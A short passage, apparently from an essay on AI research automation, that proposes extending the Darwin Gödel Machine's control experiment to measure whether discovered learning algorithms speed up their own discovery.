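None of the searches for learning algorithms repeatedly fed its discoveries back into the search, so their results can't be used to estimate $r$. Researchers could collect the necessary data by extending the Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiment. One search would use each new learning algorithm to retrain the language model that proposes the next, while another would keep its original model. If the first search needed less and less time for each doubling of efficiency on the same chips, and the second did not, discovered algorithms would be speeding up their own discovery.
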